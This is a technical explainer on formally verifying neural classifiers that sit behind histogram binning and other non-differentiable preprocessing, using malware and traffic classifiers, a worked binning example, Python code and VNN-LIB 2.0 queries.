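# Verifying neural classifiers behind histogram binning and other non-differentiable preprocessing

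## The classification pipeline and what a network verifier proves

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, not only on the inputs tested. Much of this work concerns images, where the numbers a network receives are close to those a camera recorded. Many other classifiers rely on heavier preprocessing. In a malware detector, for instance, ordinary code first counts the bytes in a program file, reads its header fields and writes the results into a fixed-length vector. The network receives only that vector. A proof about the network therefore does not cover the preprocessing, and the detector as a whole can misbehave even when the proof holds.

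The pipeline computes f(e(r)). The preprocessing e turns a raw input r (a file, a signal, a recording of internet traffic) into features, and the network f turns the features into a label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also uses the letter e, for what it calls an embedding function, and adds a third function that translates the network's output back into something the user understands. For a classifier, that last step usually just picks the label with the largest output, so f can include it. The paper's examples of e include normalising inputs and resizing an image. Histogram binning is cruder than these. It divides a range into intervals, or bins, and counts how many readings fall into each.

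### Histograms as network inputs

Malware detection is the clearest case. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (Saxe and Berlin, 2015) describes the detector of the security company Invincea. The code slides a 1,024-byte window along a file in steps of 256 bytes. For each window it computes the entropy, which measures how evenly the byte values are spread, from 0 for identical bytes up to 8. It pairs this entropy with each byte in the window, counts the pairs from all windows in a grid of 16 entropy bins by 16 byte-value bins, and flattens the grid into 256 numbers. The pairing helps because the same byte value tends to mean different things in machine code and compressed data. Three more blocks of 256 numbers bring the vector to 1,024. For one of these blocks, the code hashes the name of each function the program imports into one of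 256 slots and counts the names in each slot. On more than 400,000 files, the network caught 95% of the malware with false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless files.

Malware datasets still use these histogram features. *EMBER* (2018), an open dataset for malware research, includes both a byte-entropy histogram and a count of each of the 256 byte values, rescaled to a distribution because the file's size appears elsewhere in the vector. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) keeps both histograms in a vector of 2,568 numbers and provides that vector for more than 3.2 million files. When a file is not a Windows program, or is too malformed to parse, the histograms are among the few features the code can still compute. The classifiers released by Joyce and colleagues are ensembles of decision trees, so the dataset is good evidence that histogram features are in current use but weaker evidence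 about how often they are fed to a neural network.

In traffic classification, the raw input is a flow, the series of packets that two machines exchange, and the label might be the application that produced it. In *Replication* (2023), Finamore, Navarro and colleagues rebuilt a classifier that takes the first 15 seconds of a flow and divides both the time axis and the range of packet sizes into 32 bins. Each cell of this grid covers roughly 470 milliseconds by 46 bytes and holds the number of packets that fell into it. A convolutional network then processes the grid as an image. *DeePCCI* (2019) identifies a sender's congestion control method, the rule by which it speeds up or slows down, using a network whose only input is a histogram of packet arrival times.

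*Encrypted Internet traffic classification using a supervised Spiking Neural Network* (2021) describes a trade-off in choosing the number of histogram bins. With too many bins, training needs too much memory and computation and the network may overfit, but with too few, the histogram loses the shape that distinguishes one kind of traffic from another.

Histograms are one of several established input formats for traffic classifiers. Most classifiers take the sizes and timings of the first few packets, or the bytes inside them. Finamore and colleagues note that their grid is not a mainstream choice, because an operator who wants to prioritise traffic cannot wait several seconds for a label. *NetNN* (Razavi, Davari Fard and colleagues, 2024) uses the 1,500 packet-length buckets only for a decision-tree baseline, which reached 94% accuracy on whole flows. Its neural network takes raw packet bytes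 and timing, and reached over 99%.

In the calibration literature, "histogram binning" refers to a different technique, applied after the network has run. It groups a classifier's output scores into intervals and replaces each score with the frequency observed in its interval, so that a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance. Saxe and Berlin's system has both a byte histogram at the input and a calibration step at the output, though that step smooths the scores instead of binning them. Only the counting at the input has to be accounted for when extending a proof about the network to a claim about the file.

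### What a verifier proves

Verifiers most often check local robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network f as locally robust at an input x with correct label y if f assigns y to every x′ within distance ε of x. A common distance measure is the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the permitted x′ a box centred on x. Any point in the box that f does not label y is an adversarial example.

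Robustness is one property that a verification query can express. A query consists of a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, and the verifier must decide whether every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. For robustness, the precondition is "x′ lies in the box" and the postcondition is "y has the largest output". Cordeiro and colleagues give a different kind of example, in which a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions must not answer "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

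An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the tools on such queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a precondition with a postcondition, and a time limit. Its malware classification benchmark, MalBeWare, has 150 instances on three networks, each of which takes about 4,000 numbers as input. A tool that solves one of these instances establishes a result only about those numbers, because the query does not include the code that produced them from a file.

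A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case and so never has to answer "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a looser definition, under which a verifier is complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that a program that only searches for adversarial examples, and answers "true" when it finds none, is complete in this sense, although its "true" proves nothing. The stricter definition is more useful for comparing guarantees.

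The competition's scoring shows how the field weighs the two. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool claiming a violation to prove it, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a claim to have proved a property is harder to check.

### How the proof works

Most verifiers were designed for ReLU networks. These networks alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums, with the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which replaces negative sums with zero. Weighted sums are easy to reason about over a whole box of inputs, but ReLU's bend at zero makes verification difficult.

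Bound propagation handles ReLUs by computing, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. If the range of a ReLU's input sum lies above zero, the ReLU passes the sum through unchanged, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls it active. If the range never rises above zero, the output is always zero and the ReLU is inactive. If the range straddles zero, the ReLU is unstable, and the tool has to approximate it.

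Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere from −1 to 1, and it computes:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2z3 − z4

The property to prove is that y1 is never smaller than y2. Both sums in the first line range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. The crudest method bounds z1 and z2 separately. Each lies between 0 and 2, so z1 + 3z2 is at most 8. This bound is too loose, because no input makes z1 and z2 both equal to 2. A better method bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. When s runs from −2 to 2, ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 1 + s/2. Substituting the upper lines for z1 and z2 shows that z1 + 3z2 is at most 4 + 2x1 − x2, whose largest value is 7.

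The true maximum is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The bound of 7 is higher because it comes from a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every reachable value. The looser bound does no harm here, because z3 and z4 cannot be negative, so y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0. If the property were instead that y1 stays under 6.5, it would be true, but a tool with only the bound of 7 would have to return "unknown", so relaxation makes the method incomplete, though still sound.

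Constraint solving avoids the loss by describing the network exactly. One version, mixed integer linear programming, gives each unstable ReLU a switch δ that can only be 0 or 1. If the sum s lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, four inequalities tie the output z to the switch:

z ≥ 0,  z ≤ u·δ,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ s − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 the constraints force z to be 0, and with δ = 1 they force z to equal s, which are the two branches of the ReLU. The tool then adds the opposite of the property, here y1 < y2, and runs a solver to look for a solution. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the box. A related method, Reluplex, temporarily allows some ReLU constraints to be violated, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Both methods are exact, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number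 of unstable ReLUs.

Most current verifiers combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. The tool first tries bounds that are quick to compute. If they don't settle the claim, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each subproblem. For example, it may treat an unstable ReLU as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. On the small network, a single split is enough. Fixing z1's ReLU as active or inactive lowers the bound on z1 + 3z2 from 7 to 6 in both subproblems, which proves that y1 stays under 6.5. α,β-CROWN, which placed first at VNN-COMP 2026, uses a similar method on graphics processors and automatically adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the bounds.

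### A small example

In this example, the raw input is eight readings between 0 and 1: 0.10, 0.20, 0.24, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.74 and 0.90. The preprocessing e sorts them into four bins of equal width and passes on only the counts, h1 to h4. A linear score, 3h1 + 2h2 + h3 + h4, replaces the network, and the label is A if the score is above 13.5.

| Bin | Readings | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
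| 0 to 0.25 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.24 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.74 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counts are (3,1,3,1), the score is 15, and the label is A. Suppose an error or an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.02 in either direction. The end-to-end question is whether the label stays A under all such shifts, that is, whether f(e(r′)) = A for every r′ whose eight readings each lie within 0.02 of the originals.

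A person can work this out by hand. Verifying f would also be easy for a network verifier, because the score contains no ReLU and its minimum over any box of counts is at a corner. But the verifier's precondition must describe counts, while the question describes readings. Using the verifier therefore requires first working out which counts an error of 0.02 can produce. There is no practical general method for doing this with realistic preprocessing, a lack that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap.

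Researchers can deal with the preprocessing in five ways. They can verify only the network, over a box of feature vectors that they choose, and accept a guarantee that doesn't extend to the raw input. They can prove separately how far the features move when the raw input moves, and use that bound as the verifier's precondition. They can encode the preprocessing inside the verified model, as constraints or extra layers, so that the precondition applies to the raw input. They can treat preprocessing and network together as one program and analyse it with a program verifier, a tool built for ordinary code. Or they can run the whole pipeline on many randomly disturbed copies of the raw input, without analysing its code, and derive a statistical guarantee from the resulting labels.

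## How histogram binning breaks the assumptions of network verifiers

Verifiers handle the functions inside a network well because those functions are continuous, so a small change in a neuron's input produces a small change in its output. Histogram binning isn't continuous. A reading can move within its bin without changing any count, but crossing a bin edge by any amount lowers one count by one and raises another by one. These jumps interfere with most verification methods. Binning also makes the counts depend on one another, since a reading that leaves one bin has to enter another. This dependence causes a separate loss of precision, which can remain even when a tool handles the jumps correctly.

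### Binning as a sum of indicator functions

Suppose a bin runs from a up to, but not including, b. Its count for readings r1 to rn is

h(r) = 1[a ≤ r1 < b] + 1[a ≤ r2 < b] + … + 1[a ≤ rn < b]

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each indicator is the difference of two steps. If H(s) is 0 for negative s and 1 for every other s, then

1[a ≤ r < b] = H(r − a) − H(r − b)

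In the running example, the reading 0.40 has passed the edge at 0.25 but not the one at 0.50, so its indicator for the second bin is 1 − 0 = 1. The example's weights are 3, 2, 1 and 1, so a reading contributes 3 points, less one point for each of the edges 0.25 and 0.50 that it has reached. The score is therefore the sum, over all eight readings, of

3 − H(r − 0.25) − H(r − 0.50)

The edge at 0.75 drops out because the bins on either side of it have the same weight.

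Binarised neural networks, whose neurons output one of two values, contain the same step function. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses H as the activation function, so work on these networks is a good guide to what verifiers can do with binning.

H is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A bin's count therefore has a gradient of zero unless a reading lies exactly on one of the bin's edges, in which case the gradient is undefined.

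Binning also has no finite Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. Eight readings of 0.249 give the histogram (8,0,0,0), and adding 0.002 to each gives (0,8,0,0). Measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the counts move 4,000 times as far as the readings. Starting from 0.2499 and adding 0.0002 raises the ratio to 40,000. The ratio grows without limit as the readings start closer to the bin edge and cross it with smaller shifts, so no L is large enough. Dividing the counts by their total, as EMBER does with its byte histogram, makes the jump smaller, but the ratio still grows without limit.

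Deployed features can jump much further than this. In Saxe and Berlin's byte-entropy histogram, all 1,024 bytes in a window share one entropy value. If changing one byte pushes that value across a bin edge, all 1,024 counts move to another row of the grid. Most bytes lie in four overlapping windows, so changing one byte can move the counts from up to four windows.

### Searching for counterexamples

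Many verifiers try to refute a property before they try to prove it. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent and uses bound propagation if the search fails. Projected gradient descent starts from a permitted input, then repeatedly computes which direction lowers the correct label's score fastest, takes a step that way, and returns to the permitted box if the step has left it.

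When the inputs are readings, the chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by the gradient of the counts, which is zero, so a gradient-based search never leaves its starting point. In the running example, raising the reading of 0.24 to 0.26 lowers the score from 15 to 14, even though the gradient at 0.24 is zero. A search that fails for this reason is not evidence that the label is robust.

Researchers who train networks through a histogram have the same difficulty. *Machine-learning-based neutrino-event generation constrained by experimental measurements* (2026) notes that an ordinary histogram supplies no training signal, and replaces each step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. *Hashing with Mutual Information* (2018) uses a triangular weight centred on each bin, and *Learnable Histogram* (2018) builds a piecewise-linear version from standard network layers, including ReLUs.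 All three are soft histograms, in which a value near an edge counts partly towards both neighbouring bins. If the triangles fall to zero 0.25 from each bin's centre, a reading of 0.24 counts 0.54 towards the first bin and 0.46 towards the second.

A soft histogram can reasonably guide a search, because the tool can run each candidate through the real code. But it is a poor basis for a proof, because a property of the soft pipeline may not hold for the deployed program, which computes different counts even for unperturbed readings.

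Some tools search without gradients. SobolBox, another competition entrant, begins by spreading sample points evenly over the permitted box and running the network on each. This would work on the running example, since a random shift of up to 0.02 moves the reading 0.24 across its bin edge a quarter of the time. It is less likely to work when a violation requires many readings to cross at once. If ten readings each cross a quarter of the time, a random sample moves all ten across about once in a million attempts.

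### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L gives a quick robustness proof. If a score is m above its threshold and can fall by at most L per unit of input movement, the label can't change until the input has moved by m/L. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes Lipschitz properties among the quantities that verification methods compute.

The method works when the example's score is treated as a function of the counts. If no count changes by more than d, the score changes by at most 3d + 2d + d + d = 7d. The score of 15 is 1.5 above the threshold, so the label cannot change while every count changes by less than 1.5/7, or about 0.21. But counts change in whole units, so this guarantee covers only the original histogram.

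The score has no finite L as a function of the readings, so the method cannot certify the label for any movement, however small. In fact, the label changes only if two readings cross the edges at 0.25 or 0.50 from below. The two closest to crossing are 0.24 and 0.20. The reading at 0.20 must move by 0.05 to cross, so the label stays A for every movement smaller than 0.05.

Computing the Lipschitz constant only over the permitted box doesn't help much. If no reading can reach a bin edge, the counts are fixed and the constant is zero. If even one reading can cross an edge, there is again no finite constant. ReLU avoids this problem, despite its bend, because its slope always stays between 0 and 1. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses that range to bound the derivative of an unstable ReLU.

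Soft histograms have finite Lipschitz constants, but these grow as the approximation improves. The neutrino paper sets its sigmoid's steepness to 100. In the running example, that setting would give a slope of about 25 at each edge, so by a Lipschitz estimate, eight readings that each move by 0.02 could lower the score by 8 × 25 × 0.02 = 4. This exceeds the margin of 1.5, so the estimate would not prove even this approximate version of the property.

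### Linear bounds and exact constraints

Bound propagation uses only two straight lines per activation function. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) explains that modern verifiers keep to two lines so that they can use a specialised procedure instead of a general linear programming solver. The quality of the bounds depends on how closely the lines fit the function.

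*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes two lines that bound a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u. The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. At zero, the lines are −l·u/(u − l) apart. If the reading r can move by 0.02 from 0.24 in either direction, then r − 0.25 ranges from −0.03 to 0.01, and a ReLU on that range has a gap of 0.0075 at zero. Shrinking the range to a tenth of its width shrinks the gap to a tenth, which is why a verifier can usually improve its bounds by dividing the input box into smaller pieces.

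With a step, by contrast, the gap between the upper and lower lines is at least 1 however narrow the range around zero. H is 0 immediately to the left of zero and 1 at zero, so any upper line must be at least 1 there and any lower line at most 0. Splitting the box helps only when the cut falls exactly on the bin edge, because H is then constant on each side. A tool that makes such cuts can still reach an exact answer, but each additional reading near an edge can double the number of cases.

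The jumps in a histogram cause a subtler problem for constraint solvers. The usual condition for solving a verification problem exactly, given in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), is that the network, precondition and postcondition are all piecewise linear. A histogram technically meets this condition because its constant pieces are linear, but it jumps at the bin edges. In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) point out that mixed integer programming can represent only closed sets, which contain their own boundaries. The graph of a function with a jump isn't closed, so they add the missing boundary point, which lets the function take either value at the jump.

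For binning, this means that a reading of exactly 0.25 may count in the first bin or the second, although the real code always puts it in the second. This matters when the permitted range ends on an edge. If a reading of 0.26 can move by 0.01, the real program always keeps it in the second bin, but the model can put it in the first. If the model closes each bin's indicator separately, a reading on an edge can count in both bins or in neither.

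Verifiers have become better at handling jumps. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that existing verifiers for real-valued networks could not handle the sign function, a step from −1 to 1. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) cites later work that added sign constraints to the verifier Marabou. PyRAT, which came third at VNN-COMP 2026, supports rounding down to an integer, and the competition included 45 instances on traffic-sign networks with sign activations. A histogram's jumps alone therefore no longer prevent verification. Usually, though, the query starts from the counts, so the verifier does not have to handle the jumps. The precision of the result then depends on the description of the set of possible counts.

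### Four reachable histograms and sixteen in the box

With shifts of up to 0.02, only the readings 0.24 and 0.74 in the running example are close enough to an edge to change bin, and each can cross or not regardless of the other. The preprocessing can therefore produce four histograms:

| Readings that cross | Histogram | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3,1,3,1) | 15 |
| 0.24 | (2,2,3,1) | 14 |
| 0.74 | (3,1,2,2) | 15 |
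| Both | (2,2,2,2) | 14 |

The lowest score is 14, which is above 13.5, so the label is always A and the end-to-end property is true.

The simplest way to encode the question for a network verifier is to give each count its own interval. Across the four histograms, h1 is 2 or 3, h2 is 1 or 2, h3 is 2 or 3, and h4 is 1 or 2. These intervals are as tight as possible, since every endpoint occurs in some reachable histogram. Taken independently, however, they allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 integer vectors. The lowest score is now 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11, at (2,1,2,1), so the verifier reports a violation. But the counts in that vector add up to 6, so eight readings can't produce it.

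Requiring the counts to add up to 8 removes ten of the sixteen vectors. This leaves the four reachable histograms and two unreachable ones, (3,2,2,1) with a score of 16 and (2,1,3,2) with a score of 13. The score of 13 is still below the threshold. To produce (2,1,3,2), the reading 0.40 would have to rise to 0.50, five times the permitted movement.

| Set of counts | Integer vectors | Lowest score | Above 13.5? |
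|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable histograms | 4 | 14 | Yes |
| Intervals with a fixed total | 6 | 13 | No |
| Independent intervals | 16 | 11 | No |

Both relaxations fail to prove a property that is true. Until recently, the fixed total was also awkward to state in a standard query, because it is an equation linking several inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove such limits.

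A verifier also treats the counts as real numbers, so the box includes fractional vectors. These don't affect the result here, because a linear score has its minimum at a corner of the box, where every count is an integer, but they can with a real network. For example, a few ReLUs could subtract a narrow spike from the score that is 4 points high at h1 = 2.5 and zero at h1 = 2 and h1 = 3. No histogram's score would change, but the score of the vector (2.5, 1.5, 3, 1) would fall from 14.5 to 10.5, and the verifier could report a violation at this vector even though no set of readings can produce it.

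### Unreachable feature vectors

The extra vectors in these sets are unreachable feature vectors, meaning that no permitted raw input produces them. As with any relaxation, they can't cause a false proof, but they can leave a true property unproved. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as a limitation of incomplete verifiers, but here it affects complete ones too, because the error is in the set they are given to verify. Even a perfect verifier would reject the box of sixteen vectors, because it contains (2,1,2,1), which scores 11.

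The competition checks a counterexample by running the network on it, which doesn't catch this error. The vector (2,1,2,1) would pass because it lies in the box and the network mislabels it. Catching the error requires checking whether eight permitted readings can produce those counts.

The general cause is that intervals discard the dependence between counts. In the running example no reading can cross the edge at 0.50, so every reachable histogram satisfies h1 + h2 = 4 and h3 + h4 = 4. If h1 falls, h2 must rise by the same amount. Separate intervals can't express this, so the verifier can set both counts to their lowest values at once. The fixed total, which is the sum of the two equations, restores part of the dependence but still allows a reading to move from the lower half of the range to the upper half. Encoding the binning exactly inside the verified model can recover the full bound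 of 14.

Bounding z1 and z2 separately caused the same loss in the previous section's small ReLU network, and the loss also occurs with images. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor robotics, a camera moves along or turns about a single axis, so one number determines the whole image. The competition query replaces that number with lower and upper bounds on each of 5,376 pixel values. Most combinations of pixel values within those bounds match no camera position.

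Jumps alone don't cause this loss. Jia and Rinard's system first rounds each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step size, which makes the input jump just as binning does. They describe the possible values of each rounded pixel as an interval of integers. This is exact when each pixel varies independently, because each raw value affects only one rounded value. In a histogram, a reading that changes bin affects at least two counts.

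The proportion of unreachable vectors can grow very quickly with the number of bins. Suppose a histogram has K bins, exactly one reading lies just below each inner edge, and no other reading can cross an edge. There are K − 1 inner edges, so the preprocessing can produce 2^(K−1) histograms. Each middle bin has three possible counts, because it can lose a reading, gain one or stay level, while the first and last bins have two each. A box of independent intervals, one per bin, therefore contains 4 × 3^(K−2) integer vectors. For four bins, that is 36 vectors for 8 reachable histograms. For 256 bins, the size of a byte histogram, the box contains roughly 10^45 vectors for every reachable one. A proof can still succeed if the network labels all the unreachable vectors correctly, but none of them appeared in its training data.

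### Other kinds of feature extraction

Sorting is the mildest case. If no reading moves by more than 0.03, no entry in the sorted list does either, so gradients and Lipschitz bounds still work. But the sorted entries depend on each other, and separate intervals ignore this. For example, if the readings 0.20 and 0.24 can each move by 0.03, the sorted entries lie in [0.17, 0.23] and [0.21, 0.27]. These intervals allow the pair (0.23, 0.21), which is out of order. If the feature is a reading's rank instead of its value, small changes can again cause jumps, because two readings swap ranks when one passes the other.

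Categories cause problems even without any arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that encodes "Yes" or "No" as 0.0 or 1.0. A query can require the input to equal one value or the other, but each either-or condition makes verification take much more computation. Queries commonly allow every value from 0 to 1 instead, including values such as 0.97 that represent neither answer. One-hot encoding, which gives each category its own feature and sets exactly one of them to 1, makes the problem worse. With ten categories, letting each feature range from 0 to 1 produces a box with 1,024 corners, only ten of which are valid.

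Hashing leaves no useful way to define a small change. In Saxe and Berlin's detector, two import names that differ by one letter can land in unrelated slots among the 256. If an attacker is allowed to rename one import, its count can stay in its slot or move to any of the other 255. Intervals that cover every possibility would let all 255 slots gain a count at once, even though the rename can add a count to only one of them.

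Parsing can change the number and meaning of the features. File formats often contain fields that give the length of what follows, so altering one byte can shift the start of every later field. The parser's intermediate results also vary in size between files, which doesn't suit tools built for fixed-size arrays. Agate, an early-stage verifier entered in VNN-COMP 2026, could not process operations whose output size depends on the input.

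Branching on a computed value causes similar difficulties. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from database indexes that use one network's prediction to choose which of several second-stage networks to run. This choice was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace them all. A file parser branches this way at almost every field it reads, and a malware analyst can't simplify it in the same way without changing the detector.

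## Why preprocessing code is hard for formal tools

The running example's preprocessing fits in a few lines of Python. Suppose a file stores the number of readings in its first byte and then each reading as an 8-byte floating-point number. This function reads the file and returns the counts:

```python
def features(path):
    data = open(path, "rb").read()
    n = data[0]
    readings = []
    for i in range(n):
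        readings.append(struct.unpack_from("<d", data, 1 + 8 * i)[0])
    counts, edges = np.histogram(readings, bins=4, range=(0, 1))
    return counts
```

For the eight readings, it returns (3,1,3,1). The jumps at the bin edges come from the mathematics of binning, but nearly every line of the code adds another obstacle.

### Obstacles in a short function

Python variables have no declared types. Here `data[0]` is an integer from 0 to 255, but only because the mode "rb" makes `read` return raw bytes. With the mode "r", `data` would be text, `data[0]` would be a single character, and `range(n)` would fail. A formal tool needs to know a value's type before it can translate an operation on it into logic, and in this function the type depends on the mode string. Array shapes raise the same difficulty. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TORCHLEAN* that mainstream machine learning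 frameworks track shapes only at run time, and that shape errors are among the most common bugs in deep learning code.

The loop is harder because it runs n times, and n comes from the file. A feedforward network, by contrast, performs the same operations on every input, so a network verifier can process its layers in a fixed order. To handle the loop, a program verifier can unroll it, copying its body once for each pass up to some limit, or find an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and that every pass preserves. Unrolling is possible here because n is stored in one byte and can't exceed 255. With a four-byte count, the limit would be more than four billion.

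The count also controls which bytes the function reads. If the first byte is 9 but the file holds only eight readings, `unpack_from` raises an error and the pipeline returns no label. If the first byte changes from 8 to 6, the function ignores the last two readings and returns (3,1,2,0). The score is 13, below the threshold of 13.5, so the label changes even though all eight readings are still in the file. A limit of 0.02 on each reading doesn't restrict the first byte, so an end-to-end guarantee for files must also specify the permitted bytes.

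Parsing complicates even the movement of 0.02. The eight bytes of a floating-point number hold a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so changing one bit can move a reading by less than a billionth or make it extremely large. Some byte patterns represent infinity or NaN ("not a number").

The next line passes such values to `np.histogram`, a function in NumPy, the usual array library for Python. With these arguments, the function silently drops NaN and any value outside the range from 0 to 1, so the counts may add up to less than n. The fixed total of 8, which ruled out ten of the sixteen vectors in the previous section, therefore holds only if all eight readings are in range. The function also puts a reading of exactly 1 in the last bin, although every other bin excludes its upper edge.

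A verifier can't derive these rules from the source of `features`, because NumPy does the final counting in compiled C code and its documentation describes the behaviour in English. Somebody has to write a formal specification of the call or a simpler replacement for it, and the proof then depends on that specification or replacement being correct. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem with the networks themselves in *NeuroCodeBench*. They used standalone C code instead of PyTorch or TensorFlow, the best-known machine learning libraries, which they judged poorly suited to automated software verification because both libraries are interpreted and combine several languages in an opaque way.

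The function's behavior can also depend on which versions of Python and NumPy run it, and the source code doesn't specify them. A proof about the code therefore holds only for the versions assumed in the proof. Before NumPy 2.0, for example, adding a Python float to a single 32-bit NumPy float gave a 64-bit result, but now it gives a 32-bit one. If a program shifted its readings this way before binning them, an upgrade could move a reading near an edge into a different bin.

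### From trained model to verifier

Network verifiers avoid most of these obstacles because they analyze a computation graph instead of Python code. The developer exports the trained network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores this graph. Each node applies one operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, to arrays of numbers called tensors. ONNX's specification defines the graph, the data types and the built-in operators.

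A second file, written in VNN-LIB, specifies the property. Its assertions describe a counterexample, so they combine the precondition with the negation of the postcondition. VNN-COMP still used this pair of formats in 2026.

Many exporters use tracing, which runs the model on an example input and records the tensor operations it performs. George and colleagues warn that a trace can miss control flow, because it may contain only the operations of that one run. If someone rewrote `features` with tensor operations and traced it on the file of eight readings, the graph would contain eight passes through the loop and would ignore the ninth reading of a longer file.

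Tracing the original function could also produce a graph that ignores its input. The function converts the bytes to ordinary Python numbers and passes them to NumPy, where a tracer that follows only tensors cannot record what happens to them. The tracer could then store the counts (3,1,3,1) as a constant. The exported pipeline would give every file the label A, and a verifier would correctly prove that this useless graph is robust. If the exporter rejects the function instead, the verifier has no graph to check.

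According to ONNX's *Working Groups* page, version 1.3 added operators for conditions and loops. The file format can therefore represent code that uses them, but an exporter has to produce those operators and a verifier has to support them.

Developers usually leave the preprocessing in the data-loading code, and the exported graph begins at the features. This keeps the graph simple but can hide mistakes. George and colleagues include preprocessing mismatches among the common bugs that endanger verification, because the code still runs. If the deployed code listed the four bins in a different order from the training code, the network would still receive four numbers, and a proof about it would still succeed. Cordeiro and colleagues note that conversion to ONNX is largely manual and unverified, so the exported network may also differ from the one the developer trained.

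### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the safety profile for ONNX

When Cordeiro and colleagues criticised this route in January 2025, neither ONNX nor VNN-LIB had a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what a file means. VNN-LIB also lacked a formally defined syntax. ONNX's documentation described the convolution operator in one sentence without a formula, and for some other operators it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is more favourable to ONNX. It says that ONNX's mathematical semantics "more or less" meets the first of the paper's objectives, but that the operators will probably need more formal definitions.

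VNN-LIB has changed considerably since then. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, along with software libraries that help verifiers read it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the language's new formal grammar, type system and semantics, and formalises all three in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now refer to several networks and to their hidden layers, and it must state which number types it uses.

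In the new syntax, and without its version line, the previous section's query with intervals and a fixed total looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,4])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 2.0) (<= X[0,0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 1.0) (<= X[0,1] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 2.0) (<= X[0,2] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 1.0) (<= X[0,3] 2.0)))
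(assert (== (+ X[0,0] X[0,1] X[0,2] X[0,3]) 8.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 13.5))
```

The final assertion negates the property. The unreachable vector (2,1,3,2) still satisfies the query, so a verifier would report a violation. Replacing the fixed total with the previous section's two equations, h1 + h2 = 4 and h3 + h4 = 4, would rule that vector out and prove the label, but the user would have to derive them from the readings and the code. VNN-LIB can compare, add, subtract and multiply the numbers in a tensor and combine the results with "and" and "or". It can't read files, run loops or index a tensor at a computed position, so it can't define `features`.

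Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 of the language already had the same arithmetic operations, but the 2026 competition report describes it as unable to express linear arithmetic constraints. The missing grammar may explain the disagreement. According to Roy and colleagues, solvers had implemented incompatible variants of the language, so what a query could contain depended on the tool.

For preprocessing, the support for several networks could matter more than the arithmetic. If users managed to express the binning as an ONNX graph, they could declare it next to the classifier and assert that the binning's output equals the classifier's input. Under version 1.0, users had to merge such graphs into a single file first. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file then differed from the deployed files.

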